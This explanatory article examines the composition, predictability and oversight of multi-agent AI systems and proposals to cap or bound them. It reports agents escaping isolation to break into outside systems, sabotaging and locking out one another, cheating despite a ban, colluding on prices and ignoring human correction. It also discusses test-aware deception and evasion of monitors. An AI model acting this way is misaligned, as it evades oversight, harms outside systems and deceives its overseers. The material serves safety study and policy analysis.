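# Limits on the composition of multi-agent AI systems, and how predictable interacting AI agents are

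## Multi-agent AI systems, closed and open

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. An AI agent is a program that chooses and takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Most current agents run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use them to write code, search records and answer customers, either alone or in groups of a few to thousands. Some researchers and commentators want every such group to be finite and to match a list written before it starts, because they think nobody can foresee or stop what a looser group will do. Much of the disagreement comes from the words "finite", "open" and "unpredictable", which people use in several senses.

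### Agents and the links between them

A language model on its own only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that feeds the model its text, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. The harness runs a loop of planning, acting and observing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a program that runs this loop. It also counts every running copy of a design as a separate agent, since each copy works from its own text. Two running copies of one model with the same instructions can therefore make up a multi-agent system, if they can affect each other.

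For example, a furniture company that wants a weekly report on late deliveries and an apology email to each affected customer might give the job to five agents. A planner, which engineers call an orchestrator, divides the task and assigns the parts to the other agents. A retriever pulls the delivery records, a coder writes a script that finds the late orders and drafts the emails, and a checker tests the script on old records. An executor then runs the approved script and sends the emails.

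A link is any channel through which one agent can affect another, and the pattern of links is the topology. Here the planner has a link to each of the other four agents, and three more links join retriever to coder, coder to checker, and checker to executor, for a total of seven. The company deliberately left out a link between coder and executor so that scripts can reach the executor only through the checker.

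Suppose all five agents keep their work in one folder. The folder is shared state, meaning any file, memory, tool or service that several agents can read or change. If the executor picks up the script from there, the coder can alter it after the checker has approved it, so the link that the company left out exists after all. Reid and colleagues therefore count a common file system as a link. This arrangement is ordinary. In the agent service that OpenAI documented in October 2026, the coordinating agent and its subagents share one file system, and a new subagent does not get a separate workspace. A diagram of which agents message each other can look like a tree even when every agent can read or change every other agent's files.

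Spawning is the creation of new agents by agents already running. The coder, faced with a messy database, might start two helpers. *MAS-Lab* (2026), which describes a way of testing multi-agent systems against a written specification, distinguishes spawning from delegation, where a handoff is a message between existing agents and doesn't change which agents are in the system.

### The five parts of a composition

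The composition of a multi-agent system has five parts, and a designer can fix or leave open each of them separately.

| Part | What it settles | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Which agents, by model and instructions | Planner, retriever, coder, checker, executor |
| Number | How many at once, and how many in total | Five and five |
| Roles and permissions | What each agent does, and with which tools and data | Only the executor may send email |
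| Links | Which agents can affect which, shared state included | Seven pairs, without coder–executor |
| Rules for creating or admitting agents | Who may add an agent, and within what limits | Nobody |

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a formal definition that covers most of this table. It starts from a finite set of agents numbered 1 to N, assigns each a role with a set of permitted tasks, and describes the topology by a function C(i, j, t), which equals 1 when agent i can send a message to agent j at time t and 0 when it cannot. Because C depends on t, a system's links can change over time even when its membership is finite and fixed and its roles are fixed. The set of agents does not depend on t, so the definition includes a spawned agent only if it was numbered in advance.

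Links are the part of a multi-agent system that grows fastest. Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise links. Five agents have 10 possible links, ten have 45, and 1,200 have 719,400. (These numbers double if it matters which agent sends and which receives.) Each pair may or may not be linked, so five agents have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible topologies, and ten have about 35 trillion.

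The figure of 1,200 comes from a real case. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, a number quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, with no links between them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The formula gives the maximum number of links, however, and a system may have far fewer. If 1,200 agents can affect one another only through one of them, an orchestrator, there are 1,199 links. A limit on the number of agents therefore caps the number of possible links but does not determine which ones exist, so anyone who cares about links has to limit them too.

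### Specified assemblies and open-ended swarms

A specified assembly is a multi-agent system whose composition is finite and written down before it runs. An open-ended swarm is one whose members, number or links can change while it runs, in ways nobody listed beforehand. The delivery system as first described is a specified assembly. If the coder may start helpers as it sees fit, the system is an open-ended swarm, even if it never has more than seven agents.

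A related, older distinction is between closed and open systems. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of programs that predict what other programs will do, calls a system closed if the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together, and open if agents may enter and leave at any time, possibly without notice. Nearly all the work it surveyed assumed closed systems. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of openness, in which agents come and go, tasks come and go, or an agent's own goals, preferences and abilities change. For instance, replacing the model inside the checker changes the system even though there are still five agents in five roles. Being closed in the 2017 sense is a weaker condition than being specified, because a closed system may have links and permissions that nobody wrote down.

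Openness is also a matter of degree. Jamroga, Męski and Szreter (2013), in *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems*, measure it by the number of changes a model needs before one more agent can join. Their test case is the dining cryptographers, a protocol by which diners find out whether one of them paid the bill without learning which one. If every pair of diners needs a private channel, adding a diner to a table of n takes 10n + 54 changes. With a common broadcast channel, it takes 54 regardless of n. In a version where the diners find their own neighbours, it takes none. Jamroga and colleagues regard low numbers as good design, and for many purposes they are. But when joining requires no changes, a system can grow without anyone opening the specification, so a written list of members can become outdated without anyone noticing.

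Every system that has ever run was finite, but a finite system need not be specified. The group of agents behind OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had on the order of 10,000 members at once, and they could communicate within the group, but OpenAI's account doesn't list which agent could write to which. A rule can likewise limit the number of agents without specifying what they will be for. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, by default lets agents spawn agents down to five levels, with at most five active children each. Those two limits alone would allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants of one agent, but a separate default cap of eight running concurrently makes the practical figure much lower.

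Commercial products differ in which parts of a system's composition they leave open. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for a feature released with its GPT-5.6 models, gives a default of three subagents active at once but no fixed limit on how many a run creates in total or how many levels of subagents it has. It recommends a single agent to customers who need "a fixed, deterministic execution graph". OpenAI's *Subagents*, which covers its coding tool Codex, described a stricter default in June 2026, under which a subagent could not spawn others. OpenAI advised against loosening this without a specific need, citing "predictability risks" among the reasons.

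Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which Claude chooses the number of teammates unless the user specifies it. A team can also form without the user asking for one. The software keeps a file listing each team's members and updates it as teammates join and leave. It overwrites anything the user puts there beforehand, so the user cannot set a team's membership through this file.

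Software can enforce a multi-agent system's specification. *MANTA* (2026) describes software that checks a proposed system's groups, roles and agent budget before anything runs, rejects invalid proposals, and enforces in code which messages and evidence each agent may read. Specified systems are not rare. Reid and colleagues, who talked with a selection of companies in mid-2026, report that deliberate coordination among agents was still uncommon outside coding tools. When firms did combine agents to serve customers, one agent often passed the whole request to another, and only one was active at a time.

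### Three kinds of unpredictability

Predictability is how well someone can state an outcome, or the odds of each outcome, before the system runs. People who call a group of agents unpredictable may mean one of three things, each with a different remedy: chance decides the outcome, nobody has tested the system enough, or the outcome can't be found faster than by running the system.

A language model usually picks each next piece of text by a weighted draw, so the same five agents with the same instructions can produce one script this Monday and a different one the next. This randomness prevents a sure forecast of a single run, but not an estimate of how often an outcome will occur over many runs. Suppose the checker passes a faulty script in 2% of runs, and that runs are independent. Over 1,000 runs, the expected number of such failures is 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 ×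 0.98), or about 4.4, so any count from 11 to 29 would be unremarkable.

The calculation above assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for agents. Reid and colleagues point out that when many agents run from one design, they all share the same flaw, so failures cluster in a way the calculation does not allow for. The odds also apply only to a particular composition. If the coder has since begun to start helpers, or the checker runs on a newer model, last year's 1,000 runs are evidence about a different system. Recording the composition and keeping it fixed makes the runs comparable, but it doesn't make any single run predictable.

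Ignorance about how the agents will behave is easier to fix. Perhaps nobody has tested what happens when the retriever returns an empty file. The checker might reject the resulting script, or it might approve it, because a script with no orders to process produces no errors. An afternoon of testing would answer the question. In a swarm, the same work may never finish, because each new agent brings untested cases.

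Some systems have no randomness or hidden information, yet no method can find their outcome faster than running them. Each agent's next step depends on what the others have just produced, and there may be no formula that gives step 1,000 without working through the 999 before it. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram named this property computational irreducibility in the 1980s. Running an exact copy can still reveal the result before the real system acts, if such a copy is possible. It can be when the agents work from old delivery records, for example, but not when they depend on customers' replies to email. The property also allows less detailed forecasts. Someone who sets a timer to end the run after an hour knows that it will end within the hour, whatever the agents do.

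### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that no member shows alone and that nobody wrote into the group's design. It can still be predictable. Suppose the coder revises a script whenever the checker returns it, the checker returns a script whenever a test fails, and one of the tests is wrong. The two agents will pass the script back and forth until something stops them. Neither has a rule telling it to continue forever, but anyone who reads both rules and the faulty test can see why the pair does. Someone who has watched this happen a few times can also predict it.

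Emergent behaviour need not be harmful. If the coder keeps asking for delivery postcodes, the retriever may start to include them unasked, a useful habit that nobody designed. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines a narrower term, emergent systemic risk, for collective properties that arise from interaction, that tests of single models cannot reveal, and that reduce safety, reliability or accountability. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary page for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), retells a case that fits this definition. Several agents shared a file system, and one of them invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The other agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that a list had been lost, and put all their effort into recovering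 it, although humans repeatedly told them that it had never existed.

### Prediction and control

Control is the ability to stop a system or change its course, and being able to predict a system doesn't guarantee it. If the executor sends 4,000 emails the moment the checker approves a script, everybody in the company knows what will happen, but nobody can recall the emails once they are sent. Conversely, no one can guess what a coder that tries out wild scripts on a machine with no network connection will do next, but anyone can switch it off.

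An instruction to stop may also be only a request. In Anthropic's agent teams, the lead agent can ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate may refuse and give a reason. The user has full control, and can select a teammate and stop it with a keypress. Either way, somebody has to know that the agent exists. A specified assembly has a list of its agents in advance, and a swarm can have one too if its software keeps track of them. OpenAI's feature includes a command that returns the current tree of agents and another that interrupts any of them.

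Speed is harder to deal with because, as Reid and colleagues note, a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a human can intervene. That favours limits set before the run starts. Permissions are the simplest of these because they don't require anyone to predict what the agents will do. If the coder has no means of sending email, it will not send any, however strange its scripts become. But this guarantee holds only if the list of links between agents is complete, since the coder could still send email through an executor that runs whatever it finds in the shared folder.

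## Proposals to limit how AI agents are combined

The main proposals to restrict groups of agents each limit some parts of a composition and leave the rest open. They would cap the number of agents, restrict what each agent can know and do, divide the work into short tasks with separate roles, or make agents stop for a person after a certain number of actions. All are meant to let people oversee the result, but they differ on whether a crowd of agents or a single very capable one is harder to oversee.

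### A cap on the number of agents

Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, calls for a ban on large swarms. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, does not object to them in general, but he thinks they need a human in the loop who follows their work and can correct it. He thinks this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", because no person or team could keep track of everything a larger group does. Ten is his guess at how many agents people can follow. He cites no measurement for it and does not propose it as the legal limit.

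Davenport's evidence is a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, the code-sharing site RubyGems and several Australian government websites. These incidents show that large groups of agents can do damage. Davenport suspects that damage grows with the number of agents, but the incidents don't establish this because he has no count of the large groups that did nothing wrong, or of the harm done by agents acting alone.

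A cap also needs a rule for which agents belong to the same system. Until the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident began to exchange messages, each was a separate system and would have complied with a cap of ten. A law could instead count every agent that a company runs at once, but it would then cover thousands of unconnected customer-service agents. To exempt those, the law would have to define when agents are isolated, which requires a rule about the links between them.

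### Limits on each agent and its links

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes bounded multi-agent systems, which can have as many agents as they need but restrict each one. The paper defines an agent as bounded with respect to a set of goals if some constraint on its information, architecture, resources or available actions keeps it from attaining all those goals perfectly, or from pursuing them without cost. For example, a calculator is practically unbounded for the arithmetic it supports but heavily bounded for mathematics in general, since it can't prove a theorem.

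A limit constrains an agent only if it restricts something the agent depends on. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that looks up positions in a stored table of past games and one that calculates ahead from the current position. More computing time strengthens only the program that calculates, while more stored games strengthen only the one that looks positions up. A limit on computing time would therefore weaken the program that calculates but not the other.

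Possible bounds on agents built on language models include restricted tools, filtered inputs, limited memory, a fixed planning budget and narrow tasks. In an office assistant, for example, no single agent should be able to do all three of the following: see private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company. Otherwise, instructions hidden in a hostile web page could cause it to send the data out. Hyland and colleagues would also make communication between agents easier to inspect. Messages would follow fixed formats, records would show where each piece of information came from, and auditors could read the messages.

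One proposal represents an agent's abilities as a profile, with a separate value for each ability, such as reasoning, coding or planning. A task requires a minimum of each ability, and above some higher value an ability becomes dangerous. A general-purpose model that can do every kind of task will probably exceed several of these danger thresholds. Two specialist agents may be able to do the task together while each stays below every threshold.

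This picture assumes that danger comes from too much of one ability, but Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of modest abilities may be enough to cause harm. In the furniture company's delivery system, a retriever that can read customers' addresses can't send them out, and an executor that can send email has only the addresses it receives. Together they could leak the whole customer list. Hyland and colleagues say a future theory should predict how the limits on separate agents combine. For now, a designer can't work out a group's abilities from those of its members.

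### Limits on tasks and on unattended action

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, made an earlier case for dividing up AI systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As Hyland and colleagues summarise it, a collection of bounded AI services could do the work of a single general intelligence while making its risks easier to address. In a later essay, Drexler describes an "open agency", where "open" means that people can see the plans. Several models propose plans, and other models criticise and compare them. Separate agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, and people can revise it as results come in.

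Drexler proposes limiting agents' tasks rather than their capabilities. He points out that agents can have different roles without differing in competence, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill every role. His follow-up, *Role Architectures*, leaves the choice between plans to humans and adds limits on memory. Each agent does a short, self-contained task with designated inputs and possible actions, and then starts afresh. Some jobs need lasting memory, such as a library of engineering designs that many tasks add to. Drexler wants people to be able to audit where the contents came from and how agents use them. This matters because agents with no memory of their own can still influence later tasks through a shared library.

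A different approach is to limit how many actions agents may take in a row before they have to consult a person. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that regulators should consider what agents do as well as the computing power used to train them. Each action that a developer permits, such as a web search or a call to another program, may be harmless alone, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands is harmless. Osogami, who works at IBM Research in Tokyo and is mainly concerned with risks of human extinction, would raise the limit step by step. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions before consulting a person. Once sequences of T actions have an equally good record, the limit can rise to T + 1.

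That record can never cover every case. With 20 permitted actions, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, different sequences of ten, so a regulator would have to judge from a tiny sample. Osogami would have developers file the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Developers could count only actions that affect the outside world and leave out the agent's internal reasoning.

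For a group of agents, Osogami replaces the sequence of actions with a graph of all the agents' actions and how those actions depend on one another. A graph of N actions is acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions have a record of very low risk. The rule limits the total number of actions, so it limits the number of agents only indirectly. If the limit were 1,000 actions, one agent could take all 1,000, or 1,000 agents could take one each. An orchestrator could count the actions, but without one, the agents would have to tell each other what they had done. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

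| Proposal | Members | Number | Roles and permissions | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davenport | Open | Capped, perhaps below ten | Open | Open |
| Hyland and colleagues | Each restricted in information, tools and resources | Open | Narrow | Legible and monitored |
| Drexler | Any strength | Open | Separate roles, short tasks, budgets | Designated inputs, auditable memory |
| Osogami | Any strength | Limited only through total actions | Listed actions, with a limit before human review | Agents or an orchestrator track the group's actions |

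*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal scheme that, unlike these proposals, sets a rule for who may create new agents. The scheme would register every agent, including any created by another agent, even as a copy of itself, and tie it to a person or company with legal responsibility for it. It would also set ceilings for a whole collection of agents and prevent a copy from having wider permissions than its creator.

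### Bills and other calls in 2026

No known law limits how many agents a system may contain, how they may connect or whether they may create others. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but that threshold is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or 10,000.

Several US bills deal with dangerous AI systems, but press accounts of them mention no cap on groups of agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in September 2026, calls for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). 李's *Hugging Face安全事件成导火索* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations and binding on companies that bid for new federal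 contracts. A company that can identify its agents can also count them, which any cap would require.

A bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Ban Superintelligence Act would create a federal department to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and decide what counts as advanced, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). The department might define "advanced" to include large groups of agents, but the permits are for developing AI systems, not for combining them.

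Public statements were no more specific. Schlosser's *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell warned of autonomous swarms in September and called for federal guardrails. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), asked for limits on agents' authority, mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation before deployment. In October, an international group of scientists called for better containment of AI models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

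Researchers have also used AI to generate ideas for swarm rules. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated Americans drafted a policy. The drafts included human approval for high-stakes actions, penalties for agents that cause harm, and rules modelled on whistleblower protections. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Anthis and colleagues do not present the simulated views as a forecast of real ones, so the exercise can suggest rules but can't show that the public wants them.

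### The argument for limits

The general case for small or fully listed groups of agents rests on four premises, although none of these authors sets it out in exactly this form:

1. People must be able to oversee a group of agents.
2. Oversight fails once a group is too large or too open.
3. If people have a complete list of a group's composition, they can test the group before use.
4. The results of the test still hold when the group is in use.

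The argument for capping the number of agents depends only on the two premises about oversight. Requiring documentation of a system's whole composition is also justified by the two premises about testing, and someone could accept that requirement while doubting that large groups are a problem.

Davenport thinks people must monitor swarms of agents. He cites researchers at Google DeepMind who agree that ease of monitoring is critical to governing a swarm, but who expect agents to monitor each other. They admit that nobody has yet worked out how. Researchers could compare the options by giving the same work to groups with human monitors, groups with AI monitors, and groups with strict permissions but no monitor, and then measuring the damage each group causes.

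People can sometimes check a result without following what the agents did. The roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem produced a proof, and its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But checking a proof doesn't show which data the agents used to find it, and people came to dispute which data these agents had used.

The number of agents a person can follow depends on how fast the agents act. If each agent takes an important action every five minutes and a check takes 30 seconds, one person can keep up with ten agents. If each agent acts every 30 seconds, the same person can keep up with only one. More people can share the checking, but somebody also has to notice when actions that look harmless individually add up to harm.

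Permissions also affect how many agents a person has to watch. In the delivery system, only the executor can send email, so a person who reads the outgoing emails needs to monitor just one of the five agents. Adding twenty coders would not give that person more to read, provided the coders could affect the outside world only through those emails.

Researchers could test oversight by putting people in charge of 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents, planting harmful actions in the work, and measuring what share of them people catch and how quickly. If that share fell sharply at around ten agents, regardless of the pace of work and the tools, the result would support a cap like Davenport's. If it depended mostly on pace or permissions, lawmakers would do better to limit those. Researchers could then separate the effect of openness from that of size by repeating the experiment with two groups of equal size,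 one fixed and the other free to replace its members and change the links between them.

Hyland and colleagues argue that narrow agents are easier to verify because each has a short contract specifying its permitted inputs, outputs and tools. However, agents that pass every test separately may still do harm together, as Reid and colleagues also warn, so testers have to run the whole group. With a list, they know which groups to run.

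Even a test of the whole group mainly rules out frequent failures. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A rate just under that would still mean about 30 failures in 10,000 runs. To find out how much a list helps, researchers could test a group limited to listed agents and a group that may grow, forecast a failure rate for each, and see which forecast is closer to the rate in actual use.

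The premise that test results still hold in use is most doubtful when agents are capable enough to deceive. Osogami warns that they may behave harmlessly when they recognise a test, wait until a certain date to misbehave, or misbehave only when their supervisors are not paying attention. The same objection applies to his own rule, because an agent waiting for more freedom before misbehaving would build up a perfect record at every shorter length.

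A test also goes out of date when the composition changes, even if the only change is a file left over from last week's job. Drexler's short tasks reduce this problem, because an agent that starts afresh each time, with the same model and the same kind of input, stays close to the one the testers saw. The list may also be wrong, as it was for the OpenAI agents that officially had no links. A company could look for such problems by mixing test jobs with real ones, comparing the failure rate with the rate before release, and searching its logs for links missing from the list.

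### A few strong agents or many weak ones

A company that is allowed to run only nine agents has a reason to make each one as capable as possible and give it many tools. The bounded design instead leads to many agents that can each do little. A company could follow both limits, but nine narrow agents might not be able to do all the work.

Hyland and colleagues consider a single broad model the greater danger. They argue that larger models are harder to interpret and more able to scheme, or pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A model that holds all the data, tools and authority is also a single point of failure. Overseers can read the messages between agents that share the work, but they can't reliably work out a large model's plan from its internal activity.

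Hyland and colleagues concede that a group of agents may be harder to predict than one model, and that its members may together break into a system that none of them could enter alone. They also concede that agents may develop codes people can't read if designers keep messages short to save money. They expect bounded systems to have less general ability for the same computing power, and they recommend single models for work that depends on one shared context or a long chain of dependent steps.

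Davenport's worry applies even to messages in plain English, since somebody has to read them. By his account, the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 40-hour weeks. Software could pick out the suspicious ones, but the overseers would then depend on the software.

The case for many weak agents also assumes that the agents are in fact weak. *Role Architectures* notes that similar roles may need only different instructions to the same model. An agent made this way has fewer permissions than the broad model but the same abilities, which it can use if it gets around those permissions. Hyland and colleagues leave open whether developers can build a narrow agent from scratch or have to start with a general one and constrain it. They also don't know whether an agent with less room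 to plan would make up for it with some other resource.

A direct comparison would give a few strong agents and many weak ones the same tasks and total computing power, then count the harmful actions and how many the overseers caught. Hyland and colleagues report no such experiment. They say the most important open problem for their approach is a related one, developing a theory of when a group outperforms a single model under equal budgets, including a budget for risk.

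Even a group of narrow agents usually needs an orchestrator to divide the work. If the orchestrator sees all the information, controls all the tools and can do every kind of task, the system is in effect a single broad model with helpers. Hyland and colleagues raise this objection and offer several answers. Designers can give the orchestrator a narrow mandate to route tasks, make the rules for assigning them transparent, and send safety-critical decisions to a person or a certified system. They can also use several independent orchestrators that check each other. In some fields, they might divide coordination among several agents or institutions so that no single agent is in charge of everything.

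Limiting a planner to routing tasks works when people have already broken the work into steps. The furniture company's weekly report always goes from retriever to coder to checker to executor, so a few lines of ordinary code could replace the planner. A new problem is harder because whatever divides it has to understand it. Hyland and colleagues list how to judge whether a division is safe as an open question.

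Cross-checks work only to the extent that the orchestrators make different mistakes. Suppose each of two orchestrators misses a dangerous plan one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, both will still miss it one time in ten.

Drexler's arrangement is another way to handle new problems. A very capable model may draw up the plan, but it does not choose the plan or carry it out. This safeguard depends on whether the people choosing can judge a plan from a model that may understand the problem better than they do.

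## Behaviour that appears only in groups of agents

Advocates of limits on groups of agents want to prevent several kinds of behaviour, but a written list of members would prevent only some of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most detailed classification, which sorts failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as rival sellers do when they keep prices high.

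The furniture company's coder and checker are miscoordinating when a faulty test causes them to pass a script back and forth. They would be colluding if the checker approved every script so that both could finish sooner.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals. Fixing a system's composition in advance would reduce some of these factors more than others.

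| Risk factor | What it means | What a fixed composition would change |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Little, unless the specification also says who must share what |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or links changes the whole group's behaviour | Rules out changes that nobody approved |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour undesirable behaviour | Little, since training comes first |
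| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops | Little, since two agents are enough for a loop |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on one another's promises, or use commitments as threats | Lets agents know whom they are dealing with |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Lets testers examine the whole group beforehand |
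| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents allow new kinds of attack | Keeps strangers out, but not an attacker who controls a listed member |

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced this work, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. By August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* could cite three prominent incidents within a year that involved groups of agents, including the one in July.

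### Agents that get in each other's way

In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a group of Claude agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it by checking for a free slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Checking more often helps a single agent, but when every agent does it, hardly any work gets done. Limiting how often each agent could check would probably have helped, though a list of the agents would not have.

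In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but only one agent knew each fact that favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so one agent may be the best composition for this kind of decision.

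Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. Running 30 copies of one model therefore doesn't provide 30 independent judgements.

Even a few agents can come into conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, for example by locking one another out. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour episodes. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

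A cap of ten agents would not have prevented any of this. A full specification might have, because anyone who read all three sets of instructions would have noticed the contradiction. Narrower permissions would also have helped, since an agent that can't change other agents' accounts can't lock them out. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, where the instructions may come from people who have never discussed them with each other.

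### Conventions that nobody chose

A group can settle on a shared habit that nobody planned. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with the naming game, in which two players try to pick the same name without conferring. At each step, a program drew two agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own last five games. Its instructions did not mention a population or explain where its partners came from, and agents earned no points for agreement across the whole group.

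Every agent in a population still ended up using the same letter, by about the 15th round with three of the four models tested and later with the oldest model, Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds. In a version with only two letters, agents almost always kept their letter if they had matched their first partner and switched if they had not. Once a letter is slightly more common, its users match more often and keep it, while users of the other letter fail more often and switch.

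Groups of agents favoured one letter even though the agents showed no significant preference when tested alone. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no history picked each about half the time. Llama 3 agents picked M in 2,435 of 5,000 first choices, yet all 40 of their populations settled on M, so chance alone did not decide which letter won.

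The bias comes from the way agents respond to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed twice, first by playing Q against M and then by playing M against Q, plays M 55% of the time in its next game. If the two letters were interchangeable, an agent with the mirror-image history would play Q 55% of the time, but it plays Q only 15% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, the chance that an agent plays M in the third game is 56%, and later games increase M's lead. A tester could therefore find the source of the bias in a single agent, but only by giving it a range of histories rather than testing just its first choices.

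The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Next, the researchers started populations in full agreement on one letter and included committed agents, which always played the other letter. They counted how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Runs that settled on M, of 40 | Population in the test with committed agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
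|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% of the population (1 of 48) to 67% (16 of 24). A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. Each threshold comes from ten runs, or only three for Llama 3, so the 1-in-48 figure is rough.

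Each of these populations had a fixed number of copies of one model, a single role and a fixed rule for who met whom. Fixing these things didn't prevent a convention from forming or determine which one formed. A fixed list of agents would be more useful against a deliberate takeover, since outsiders couldn't join, though an attacker who controlled one listed agent might sometimes succeed. Because the experiment involved letters and points, it is weak evidence of how easily agents would give up a convention that mattered to their work.

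Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a more harmful habit that spread in a Google DeepMind experiment. DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 maths problems and forbade them to cheat. Some found ways to cheat anyway, and cheating suddenly spread to others. Some agents tried to counter it but had no tools to stop the agents that cheated. DeepMind had set up all 100 agents, so a list of approved members would not have excluded the first ones to cheat. Allowing agents to reject each other's false proofs might have helped more.

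### Collusion between sellers

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the level that competition would produce. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that agents built on language models can do this without an explicit agreement. Two agents were instructed to earn long-run profit and set prices for competing products over many rounds. They could communicate only through their prices, which rose well above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of the instructions greatly changed how far prices rose, and the agents often mentioned in their written reasoning that they wanted to avoid a price war.

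Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents, all of which paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny. Sellers of identical goods also end up with equal prices when they compete, so the test for collusion is whether the price stays above the competitive level, which Fish and colleagues calculated for comparison.

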